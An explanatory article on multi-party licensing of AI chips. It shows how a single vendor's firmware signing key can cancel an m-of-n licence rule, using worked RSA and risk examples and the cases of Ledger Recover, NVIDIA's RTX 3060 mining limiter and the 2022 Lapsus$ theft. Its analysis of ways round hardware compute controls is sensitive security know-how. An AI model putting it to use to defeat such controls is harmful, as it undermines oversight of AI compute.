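# Firmware signing as a way around multi-party control of AI chip licences

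## How chip licences and signed firmware work

In writing on AI policy, a chip licence is a short digital message that permits one particular processor to do a fixed amount of computing. The processor checks the message before it starts work and halts when it has used up that amount. Researchers have proposed such licences for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies buy by the tens of thousands to train and run AI systems. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States already controls which countries may buy the most advanced AI chips. A licence would let a government, or some wider group, decide whether a chip keeps working after it is sold.

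In some versions of the proposal, a chip accepts a licence only if several independent parties have signed it, so no single authority can issue one. In the designs closest to use, firmware would check those signatures. Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip or board and controls how the hardware behaves. Chips accept firmware only if it carries a valid signature of its own, which normally comes from the vendor (the company that designs the chip) rather than the parties that sign licences.

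### Why more than one party

Policymakers are interested in chips partly because they are easier to control than data and algorithms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can keep from others. The supply chain also runs through a handful of companies, including NVIDIA, which designs chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which manufactures them. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips.

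O'Gara and colleagues list several dangers that such a rule might address, including misuse by criminals and an arms race between states. Another is that AI could concentrate power, for instance by giving an autocratic government the means to watch a whole population. Government control of the chips does not remove that danger. A licensing authority with the only key can shut down a competitor's or a university's data centre while still licensing its own. A company that holds the key has the same power over its customers and rivals. An official with access to the key at either body might use it without the rest of the organisation knowing. If any five of eight parties must sign a licence, no single authority, company or official can do this alone.

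The same paper gives reasons to distrust both companies and governments as sole keyholders. O'Gara and colleagues prefer public bodies to companies as overseers, because competition pushes companies to release models before they have assessed the risks. They also warn that carelessly built mechanisms could help governments extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Rival states have a further reason to want a key each. If two governments agree to limit large training runs and only one of them can issue licences, the other has in effect given a competitor the power to switch off its chips.

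James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives a plainer reason, the risk of theft. Chip owners who obtained a lone regulator's signing key could forge licences, but one stolen key would not be enough if several regulators had to sign each licence.

These controls do not limit what a licensed chip computes. If the parties approved a data centre for weather forecasting and its owner then used it for surveillance, they would get no warning, and their remedy would be to withhold the next licence. The arrangement also needs parties who are actually independent. If eight agencies that answer to one president control the key, it is well protected against theft by outsiders but hardly protected against misuse by the president.

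### Digital signatures and m-of-n rules

Chip licences and signed firmware both rely on digital signatures, which let anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may read. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a file, and anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file.

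A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the mechanism. The signer picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a public exponent, 3. Knowing the primes lets the signer work out the matching secret exponent, 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by cubing 16 to get 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. If someone changes the message to 5 but keeps the same signature, the check still gives 4, which no longer matches. Anyone can find the prime factors of a number as small as 33 and so work out the secret exponent. Real keys use a product of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in a practical time with existing computers.

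A firmware image is too large to sign directly, so the signing software first reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, then signs the hash. Changing a single bit of the image produces a different hash, so the old signature is no longer valid.

A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. The check would succeed even if that person had stolen the key, was acting under orders or had misread the code.

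An *m*-of-*n* rule requires signatures from any *m* of *n* named parties, where *m* is at least two. In a licensing scheme, these parties are the licensors, who each hold one of the keys needed to issue a licence. Anyone issuing a false licence must obtain *m* keys. Blocking a licence takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, since any fewer would leave at least *m* willing signers.

| Rule | Keys needed to issue a licence | Refusals needed to block one |
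|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

Petrie suggests two thirds of the approved regulators as one possible threshold, which would be the bottom row if there were nine regulators. He adds that the choice is partly political, since it depends on which organisations are responsible for AI chips.

Requiring more than one key can make a scheme much more secure. Suppose, for illustration, that each key has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. A single-key scheme then has a 5% chance of failing that year. Under a 2-of-3 rule, if the compromises are independent, the chance of losing at least two keys is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because three licensors who keep their keys in the same model of secure device, or who are subject to the same courts, may lose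 all three together.

A chip can require approval from any *m* of *n* licensors in two ways. With a multi-signature, it stores all *n* public keys, checks each signature separately and counts the valid ones. With a threshold signature, the licensors hold shares of one key, and any *m* of them can jointly produce a single ordinary-looking signature, which the chip checks against one public key.

### An offline licence, step by step

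"Offline" means the chip needs no network connection, because the owner can carry the licence to it as a file. Petrie took the idea from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. Both surveyed many mechanisms in broad terms. Petrie wanted to design the simplest version that would work, ideally one that a vendor could send as a firmware update to chips already in use.

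Petrie's licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, carries a licence number, and states an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or about six to twelve days of running, since chips of this kind typically run at one to two billion cycles a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is simple to regulate. He aimed only to turn chips on or off, and left finer controls for later.

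A chip under this scheme goes through the following steps.

1. The chip starts up, completes the check on its own firmware, and searches its local memory for a licence.
2. It compares the device ID in the licence with its own ID. The two must match.
3. It compares the licence number with the highest number it has accepted before. The new number must be larger.
4. It confirms that the allowance makes sense, for example that it is not negative.
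5. It tests the signature against the regulator's public key, which sits inside the vendor-signed firmware.
6. If no licence in memory passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and does no computing.
7. If a licence passes, the chip records its number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
8. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first search.

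The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the licence number prevents the owner from reusing it on the same chip. The chip stores only the highest licence number it has accepted, so an owner has to use licences in order. For example, a chip that has accepted number 8 will never accept number 7.

Most of the problems come from the memory that holds this number. An owner can write to standard flash memory, and so could restore an earlier state in which the licence was unused. Petrie would prefer the one-way counters that already guard against old firmware. These are built from eFuses, tiny links in the silicon that a chip can blow but never restore. But he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one bit, a hundred licences of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each would cover between about a year and a half and a little over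 three years of continuous running. Petrie therefore proposes larger allowances, but these would let a chip run longer after its licensors decided to stop it. In his basic design, a chip also loses its remaining allowance whenever it powers down, so the owner of a larger licence could lose more in a power cut.

For chips without suitable memory, he describes an arrangement in which the chip generates a request containing fresh random data at each start. The owner passes the request to the regulator, which signs it. An old reply is useless because it was signed for different random data. The chip therefore needs a reply from the regulator at every start, whereas the basic design lets an owner store several licences.

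An owner could save licences for the day when regulators stop approving them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for evidence that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. He also concedes that people with physical access might interfere with the meter. As a partial remedy, he proposes comparing readings from several of the chip's clocks and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree. He gives no general defence for the part that halts the chip, because the right one depends on how the vendor builds it.

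Petrie does not settle who should issue the licences. He advises against using the vendor, which would have a conflict of interest because refusing a customer brings bad publicity, but he accepts that the vendor's servers could deliver licences signed by others. Chip owners would submit their device IDs through a web portal or even by email, and regulators could ask about the chips' purpose and location at the same time.

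Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. A more secure version in dedicated hardware would take two to four years. These are rough figures from someone outside the companies, and Petrie acknowledges that the answer depends on details that vendors do not publish. He expects a licence check to be simpler than the restriction NVIDIA placed on cryptocurrency mining with some of its GPUs in 2021, because a licence check does not require the chip to tell one type of work from another.

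### Secure boot and the H100

An owner who could replace the firmware could skip every step above. Four features of modern chips affect whether an owner can replace it. Petrie illustrates them with the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Developers have used hundreds of thousands of H100s to train leading AI models.

Secure boot is a start-up check that refuses firmware without a valid signature. According to a March 2024 NVIDIA product brief, which Petrie quotes, a device called the CEC performs this check on the H100 NVL board. The CEC "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM before permitting the GPU to boot", where the ROM is the memory that stores the GPU's firmware. Because the CEC checks the ROM before the GPU runs any code from it, altered code cannot interfere with the check.

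NVIDIA's sentence covers one image, the contents of the GPU's firmware ROM. It does not specify whose public key the CEC uses or who signs the code the CEC runs. Petrie assumes the signer is the chip's manufacturer, as is usual for secure boot. NVIDIA's later description of its monitoring service is consistent with this, since it mentions reference records produced by each build of the vBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. A complete list of images and signers would matter a good deal for a licensing scheme, because a licence check is protected only by the signature on the image that contains it.

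Signature checks alone cannot stop an owner from running old firmware. If a vendor adds the licence check in version 20, an owner may still have a copy of version 19, which has a genuine signature but no licence check. Rollback protection uses a counter that can only increase. Once the counter reaches 20, the chip rejects version 19 despite its signature. Vendors could set the counter in the factory for new chips, but for chips already sold, Petrie's plan relies on owners to raise it when they install the update. He notes that every signed release at or above the counter remains usable, so owners who never update past a release with a security hole can keep using it indefinitely. Vendors therefore have to test each release thoroughly and raise the counter again after they fix a flaw.

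Key revocation protects against a stolen signing key, which the counter cannot do because the thief can give a false image a version number high enough to pass. Revocation makes a chip reject everything signed with the stolen key, and the vendor then signs with a replacement key that the chip already accepts. NVIDIA's brief lists both revocation and rollback protection as functions of the CEC. Revocation fails if the chip never receives the instruction to drop the key, and a chip with no network connection receives only what its owner brings to it.

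Secure boot, counters and revocation all operate inside the chip, where a regulator in another country cannot see them. The regulator therefore needs attestation, a signed report from the chip stating which firmware it is running. In the version Petrie describes, each chip has its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. The chip signs information about itself, and the recipient checks the signature. A licensing regulator would want the report to include the licences the chip has used and the value of the rollback counter, which shows that the owner can no longer load the old firmware.

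NVIDIA now runs a similar service. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU while it operates, and the GPU signs them with certificates that trace back to NVIDIA. The program sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference records from NVIDIA's firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. An outsider who relies on the result has to trust NVIDIA for the certificates, the reference records and the verdict.

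That service supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of GPU. It does not cover Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100, but an H100 may be able to attest by another route. In 2024 Petrie inferred that the H100 already had every feature he rated as highly important, because its rollback protection requires memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. He could not tell how much of that memory remained free to record licences.

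### The position in December 2026

When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software in December 2025, it said that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". A licence check that halts a chip would ordinarily count as a kill switch, so by NVIDIA's account its chips had no such check at that time, under the control of one party or several.

The software, which NVIDIA calls Fleet Intelligence, has since become central to the company's response to smuggling. It began as an optional tool that let data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, it can also estimate a GPU's location from reported data and network delays, and cloud firms in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to get official partner status. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced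 that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI computing. The requirement is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

Fleet Intelligence does not lock chips. NVIDIA describes the program on the customer's server as read-only and unable to change a GPU's setup or operation. A chip that disappears from the reports may prompt an inspection, but it will compute as well as before. Coverage is also modest. NVIDIA says it includes more than 100,000 GPUs, and O'Gara and colleagues cite 100,000 H100s as an example of what a single leading developer uses to train its systems.

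Congress has also concentrated on location. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, with Illinois Democrat Bill Foster as a co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a similar bill in the Senate the week before. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the House bill would require chip companies to include technology to verify the location of their chips before export. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. However, Foster told MIT Technology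 Review, in an interview relayed by the Argentine news site Infobae, that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

The bill was close to passage at the start of December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, by the second week of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final text that the two chambers had been negotiating. His was the last approval needed, according to unnamed people cited in Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The package still had to be published and passed.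 In its present form the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, facility inspections, sworn company statements or a signal from the chip itself could satisfy the requirement. The authorities would learn where a diverted chip was but could not turn it off.

While Foster was still preparing legislation, he told Reuters that he planned a bill with two parts, one to track chips and the other to stop them from booting without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act took up the tracking. He now says he will return to the licensing part next year with a proposal to require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Infobae's report does not specify who would sign those licences or whether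 they would need more than one signature.

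## Why one firmware signer can cancel a several-party licence rule

Because Petrie puts the regulator's public key inside the vendor-signed firmware, an owner cannot swap it for another without invalidating the vendor's signature.

This protection depends on who controls the vendor's signing key. Besides suggesting the two-thirds rule for licences, Petrie warns in a short passage on leaked keys that the manufacturer must also keep its firmware key secure, because anyone who has it can make modified firmware look genuine. An attacker could steal the key, or get a manufacturer's employee to add a backdoor or build a modified version. Petrie does not suggest a similar rule for firmware.

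A malicious engineer is harder to guard against than someone who steals the signing key. Better storage makes the key harder to steal, but it does not stop an engineer from hiding a backdoor in an ordinary release, which the vendor's staff will then sign in good faith.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international limits on AI computing, identifies licence forgery as a key enforcement risk and recommends secure key management to prevent it. But someone who can sign firmware doesn't need to forge a licence, because they can sign firmware that skips the licence check.

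### What a new image could change

In a firmware-based scheme the licence check is code, and the settings it uses are data stored alongside that code. A new image with a valid signature could alter any of them:

- the check itself, by leaving it out or treating every licence as valid;
- the trusted keys, by replacing the regulators' public keys with one that the chip's owner controls;
- the value of *m*, by lowering it from three signatures to one;
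- the meter, by making it count down slowly or not at all;
- the record of used licences, by ignoring it so that one licence works repeatedly.

The toy signature scheme described earlier shows what replacing a key does. Suppose a new firmware image stores 85 (5 × 17) as the public number instead of 33. Whoever chose those two primes can work out the matching secret exponent, 43, and use it to sign the message 4, which gives the signature 64. The chip cubes 64 to get 262,144 and divides by 85, which leaves 4, so it accepts the licence. With the original image, the chip would have divided by 33, got a remainder of 25 and rejected the licence.

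Licensors would notice some of these changes more easily than others. If an image removes the check, the chip's owner stops asking for licences. If it slows the meter to a tenth of its proper speed, the owner can keep requesting genuine licences at a believable rate while doing ten times as much computing as the licensors approved.

### The effective threshold

The effective threshold is the smallest number of parties who together can get a chip running without a proper licence. To find it, list every authority that can alter something the licence check depends on, count how many parties each one needs in order to act, and take the lowest count:

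*t* = min(*m*<sub>L</sub>, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>, …, *m*<sub>k</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>L</sub> is the number of licensors who must sign a licence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>k</sub> are the counts for the other authorities, such as the firmware signer. With a 3-of-5 licence rule and a vendor that signs firmware alone, *t* = min(3, 1) = 1. Raising the licence rule to 5-of-5 leaves *t* at 1. If new firmware also needed signatures from three of five approvers, *t* would be 3. The count excludes the chip's operator, who would have to load the forged licence or false firmware image.

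A vendor may not be the only firmware signer on the list. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that several components of an AI accelerator typically have their own firmware and come from different manufacturers. The network controller, for example, can read the GPU's main memory directly. Its firmware signer belongs in the formula only if that firmware can change the check, the meter or the memory they use. Outsiders would struggle to determine this because accelerator designs are generally proprietary.

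The formula should also include anyone who can change the voting rule. In the update process that Petrie and Aarne describe, an update could change who approves later updates and how many votes those updates need. If two parties could pass such an update, the effective threshold would be 2, even if the official threshold were higher.

### A worked example

Suppose that three of five licensors must sign each licence, and that each key has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker obtains at least three keys is

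10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000078,

or about 0.008%. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three keys and four keys out of five.

If the vendor also has a single firmware signing key with the same 2% risk, an attacker can defeat the scheme by obtaining either enough licence keys or the firmware key. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.000078) × (1 − 0.02), or about 2.01%, which is roughly 260 times the risk without the firmware key.

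| Licence rule | Firmware rule | Effective threshold | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Firmware cannot alter the check | 3 | 0.008% |
| 3 of 5 | One vendor key | 1 | 2.01% |
| 5 of 5 | One vendor key | 1 | 2.00% |
| 3 of 5 | Separate 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.016% |

Adding licensors barely reduces the total risk while the vendor signs firmware alone, because the total can never fall below the vendor's own 2% risk. A separate 3-of-5 rule for firmware gives an attacker two equally difficult routes, so the risk is about double that of the licence keys alone.

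The 2% is an illustrative assumption, and a large vendor may well protect its key better than an average licensor does. If the vendor's risk were 0.2%, the total would be about 0.21%, still some 27 times the risk from the licence keys. To add no more risk than the licence keys do, the vendor would have to keep its chance of compromise at or below about one in 13,000 a year.

### Keys that fail together

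All of these figures assume that each key fails independently, which may not be true if licensors buy the same equipment. Suppose all five keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that stores and uses keys, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw exposing every key in that model. The chance of losing the licence keys is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000078, or about 1.01%, 130 times the figure for independent failures.

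If only two of the five licensors use that model, the flaw gives the attacker two keys, and they still need a third from one of the other licensors. The total drops to about 0.07%. A shared flaw can therefore defeat a 3-of-5 rule by itself only if at least three licensors have it.

Researchers at Ledger, a Paris company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, found flaws of this kind in one model of HSM. The flaws let an attacker recover the secrets inside, and the researchers also found a way past the HSM's firmware signature check. Like a licensed AI chip, an HSM is only as safe as the control over who can install new firmware on it. If three licensors used a model whose firmware could read the stored keys, the HSM maker's firmware signer would belong in the formula, and *t* could be 1 even if the AI chip's own firmware needed three approvers.

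Devices can also share a fault in how they generate keys. An attacker can guess keys made from poor random numbers, so a flaw in one product's random number generator would affect every licensor who used that product. Guillemet (2026), in *Open Source Is Not A Security Property*, linked an August 2026 exploit of Coldcard, a brand of cryptocurrency wallet, to randomness. Charles Guillemet is chief technology officer of Ledger, which competes with Coldcard.

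Shared ownership has the same effect as shared equipment. Ledger (2023) reports that releasing an update takes signatures from several people "with different interests in the company". That is a sensible defence against one disloyal employee, who would need accomplices, but a much weaker one against the company's management, which employs all the signers, or a government that orders the company to sign. It makes sense to count people when the threat is a disloyal employee, and organisations when it is management or a government. The same goes for licensors. If one parent company owns three of the five, one instruction from its board can produce three signatures, which reduces the effective threshold to 1.

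### Why the existing safeguards leave the gap open

Rollback protection does not close the gap, because whoever holds the signing key can give a false image a version number above the counter.

Attestation is a more serious objection, because a licensor with a list of approved firmware images could refuse a new licence to any chip that reported an image not on the list. Licences could also restrict firmware directly, as in a variant that Petrie and Aarne describe, where each licence states the lowest firmware version the chip may run.

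Both measures work only on owners who want another licence. A chip without a licence check needs no licence, so its owner can stop sending reports and keep computing. The missing reports would be a clue, and Petrie recommends unannounced inspections where possible. However, reports may also stop because a chip has broken or its owner has stored it away. Petrie and Aarne, writing about companies under domestic regulation, expect that a cheat might tamper with a small number of devices that it could plausibly report as lost. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing thousands of missing chips.

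If the licensing firmware compiles the attestation report, a false image could fill it with whatever the licensors expect to see. A separate component that measures the image before it runs would make a false image harder to hide. But a vendor that supplies the reference records, as NVIDIA does today, could build a false image, willingly or under pressure, and add a matching record for it.

A third reply is that the signer still needs the chip's operator to install the image. This does prevent a thief with the key from secretly freeing somebody else's chips from a distance, but the operator is the person the licence is meant to restrain. A smuggler, or a government that has decided to break a treaty, would install the image. If anything, a leaked image would suit such an operator better than a physical attack. Petrie says it is most important to stop attacks that someone could repeat cheaply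 across thousands of chips, and a single signed image can run on every chip of the same model unless the vendor ties each copy to one device.

Petrie and Aarne raise a similar worry about a design in which tampering would destroy the key a chip needs to decrypt its own firmware. A sophisticated attacker would need only one working copy of the firmware to unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

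Vendors could make leaks less useful by delivering each update individually. According to Ledger's *Threat Model*, the company signs firmware upgrades and sends them from its own HSM to each wallet through an encrypted channel, after the HSM and wallet have authenticated each other. A thief would then need access to the HSM as well as a copy of the file. For AI chips, however, each update would require a live exchange with the vendor, which conflicts with offline licensing's aim of working for chips with no network connection. The vendor could also still sign any firmware it likes.

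The vendor's own interests offer only partial protection. A chip company that signed an image to defeat export controls would risk prosecution and the loss of its reputation, which probably deters most companies most of the time. But Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars wrongly pass their tests. A firmware signer could do the equivalent with far fewer people. The vendor's good intentions also don't protect against theft.

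### The same signature can lock chips

A firmware signer can also stop owners from using their chips. A new image could replace the regulators' keys, so that the chip rejected every genuine licence, or could stop the chip from computing at all. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three licensors must refuse to block a licence, but a vendor that signs firmware alone could stop the same chips without consulting any of them. Petrie and Aarne give this as a reason for putting updates to a vote, so that no single actor could impose excessive restrictions.

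The operator's consent matters more here, because nobody would knowingly install an image that disables their own chips. Owners can ignore updates that the vendor only publishes, but a licensing scheme gives authorities reasons to remove that choice. For chips already sold, Petrie proposes that governments compel owners to install the licensing firmware, or make installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in export decisions. A licence that requires a minimum firmware version goes further, because an owner who declines the update eventually loses the use of the chip.

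These measures are all meant to stop owners from avoiding the licence check, but each could also push owners into installing a harmful image. If that image had raised the counter, rollback protection would prevent the owner from going back to the release that worked, and the owner would have to wait for the vendor to sign a newer one.

### Ledger's recovery firmware

Ledger sells hardware wallets, which hold the secret keys to a person's cryptocurrency and use them to sign transactions. The keys sit in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip like those in bank cards and passports. In November 2022 Ledger stated that a firmware update could not extract keys from the secure element, according to a post that the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless reproduced. In 2023 Ledger's customers learned that this promise depended on the company's firmware signature.

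The following May the company announced Ledger Recover, an optional backup service for the 24-word phrase that restores a lost wallet. According to The Block's *Ledger CTO on Recover private key access*, the wallet splits the phrase into three encrypted fragments and sends one each to Ledger, Coincover and a third company that Ledger had not named. A customer who loses the phrase proves their identity to two of the companies, whose fragments are enough to rebuild it.

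Customers reacted angrily because they had assumed that the phrase could never leave the device. Ledger's support account then wrote on Twitter that "it is and always has been possible to write firmware that facilitates key extraction", and that customers had always trusted the company not to release such firmware. Ledger deleted the post. CoinDesk's *Ledger Continues to Defend Recovery System* (2023) also quotes a spokesperson saying that Ledger could not extract keys, because any action involving them needs the user's approval on the device.

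The spokesperson was describing firmware that Ledger had released, while the support account was describing firmware that Ledger could release. Ledger's 2023 security analysis says that the wallet's operating system, which runs on the secure element, requires the user's consent. Ledger signs that operating system, so it could also sign a version that doesn't require consent. Guillemet accepted the underlying point on a podcast, saying that the software inside the secure element "can be changed" and "has access to the secret".

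Ledger Recover has a 2-of-3 rule, like some proposed licensing schemes, so no one company can rebuild a phrase from its own fragment. But the complete phrase is still on the wallet, whose firmware only Ledger signs. By the formula above, the effective threshold for the phrase is min(2, 1) = 1.

Ledger (2019) had already listed malicious firmware as a threat that would give an attacker full control of the device, in a document written for a French security certification of its Nano X wallet. The document also assumed that Ledger operates its HSM properly. An evaluator who accepts that assumption can test how well the wallet resists outsiders, but has no reason to ask what the company itself might sign. A certificate for a licensed AI chip would have the same limit if it rested on a similar assumption about the vendor.

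Pascal Gauthier, Ledger's chief executive, apologised for how the company had announced the service and promised in *Ledger Recover* not to release it until Ledger had published more of its code. CoinDesk's *Ledger Recover Fiasco Exposes Gap Between Blockchain Ideals and Technical Reality* (2023) observed that the delay did not remove the company's ability to move keys through an update. Christopher Allen, a wallet specialist at the non-profit Blockchain Commons, told CoinDesk that Ledger had exposed a weakness that all wallets have to some extent because of the limits of current chips. Ledger's co-founder Éric Larchevêque called the affair a public relations failure and denied any technical failure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ledger's Ex-CEO Says 'False Sense of Trustlessness Went Into Pieces'* (2023) quotes his view that treating the manufacturer as an adversary "can't work at all".

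The dispute was over what Ledger could do, an ability CoinDesk called theoretical. Wallet owners also have a defence that chip licensors lack, because they can decline an update they distrust and have good reason to do so. The owner of a licensed AI chip may want the update that the licensors fear.

Three years later, Ledger still asks its customers for much the same trust. Guillemet wrote in August 2026 that most of its code is open to inspection, but that the lowest level of the operating system remains closed because of a confidentiality agreement with the secure element's manufacturer. He was defending his company's choice, but one of his arguments also applies to AI chips. He wrote that even if a company published everything, a customer could not prove that their chip matched the published design.

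## Stolen keys, leaked keys and mistaken releases

Ledger's customers were angry about firmware that the company could sign but had not. In 2021 NVIDIA sold graphics cards that deliberately ran one kind of calculation at half speed, and within a month it accidentally signed and released software that removed the limit. This is the closest public case to a vendor undoing a licence check on its own chips.

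### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by running one calculation on the cards around the clock. On 18 February, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that it would make its next card, the RTX 3060, less useful to miners. The card's driver, the software the operating system uses to control it, would detect the calculation used to mine Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. NVIDIA also launched a separate line of cards for miners.

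NVIDIA told the technology press that the RTX 3060's mining limiter was "not just a driver thing", because the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware had to complete a secure handshake (Legit Reviews, *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*). Signature checks on the firmware and the driver kept out altered versions.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February. About two weeks later NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and people who test early versions of Windows, and two hardware news sites found that the card could mine cryptocurrency at full speed with it. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes NVIDIA's Bryan Del Rizzo as saying that a developer driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the mining limiter in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver.

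Withdrawing the driver achieved little, because it had no expiry date and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so this was the first version that miners could keep using to avoid it. Smith told a reader that NVIDIA had made "a mistake that they can never undo".

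The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly use Linux, and because some of NVIDIA's other checks still worked, such as one on the width of the connection between card and computer. A small miner who met the conditions could earn about $5 a day from each card.

NVIDIA announced its repair on 29 April. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, cards shipped from mid-May would not work with any driver older than version 466.27. The repair therefore took effect about two months after the mistake and never covered cards already sold. Smith guessed that NVIDIA had blown an eFuse or two in the new cards so that they would reject the old start-up firmware, and that the newer firmware then required the newer driver. If so, this was the same kind of rollback protection that a licensing scheme would use.

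The faulty driver was version 470.05 and its replacement was 466.27, because NVIDIA numbers its development and public releases in separate series. A counter that compared those numbers would have treated the faulty driver as newer and let it through. A vendor therefore needs a separate security version number that rises with each fix, regardless of the marketing or engineering number.

The limiter lasted another year and a half but became less effective. NVIDIA extended it to more cards in May 2021. Almost a year later, after months of partial success, the mining company NiceHash bypassed it completely on most of those cards with its own software (Club386, *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*). NVIDIA tightened the limiter again in driver 512.95, but Guru3D's *NVIDIA re-enables LHR on its graphics cards with new driver* noted that miners could install the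 previous driver. In October 2022, NVIDIA's new Windows and Linux drivers apparently stopped applying the limit at all. *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) based this on a Reddit user's tests, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the release notes did not mention the change. Ethereum no longer used mining by then, so few people had reason to object.

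Petrie cites the limiter only to judge how hard a licence check would be to write. The limiter's history is better evidence of how hard it would be to keep such a check in place. NiceHash had to work for months to defeat the limiter. NVIDIA disabled it twice with no stolen key or forged signature, once by accident and once, it seems, because it no longer saw the point.

NVIDIA's engineers already had code that switched the mining limiter off. A vendor that puts a licence check on its chips will probably keep similar code, because it would be impractical for its engineers to apply for a licence every time they test a chip. Even if several regulators had jointly controlled permits to mine at full speed, a miner with driver 470.05 could have done so without a permit.

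### The 2022 theft from NVIDIA

Less than a year after the mistaken release, thieves tried to make NVIDIA lift the limit. NVIDIA discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022 and acknowledged in its *Security Notice* (2022) that the intruder had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information. According to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022), an extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had spent about a week inside NVIDIA's systems and copied a terabyte of data, including circuit schematics, firmware and "everything about Falcon", a security technology built into NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA never confirmed the size of the theft.

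The group first demanded that NVIDIA issue a firmware update to remove the limiter from all its 30-series cards. In a message that Sophos reproduced, the group threatened to publish its folder of hardware files if NVIDIA did not comply. NVIDIA refused. The group then leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees and demanded that NVIDIA open its driver code to the public, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported.

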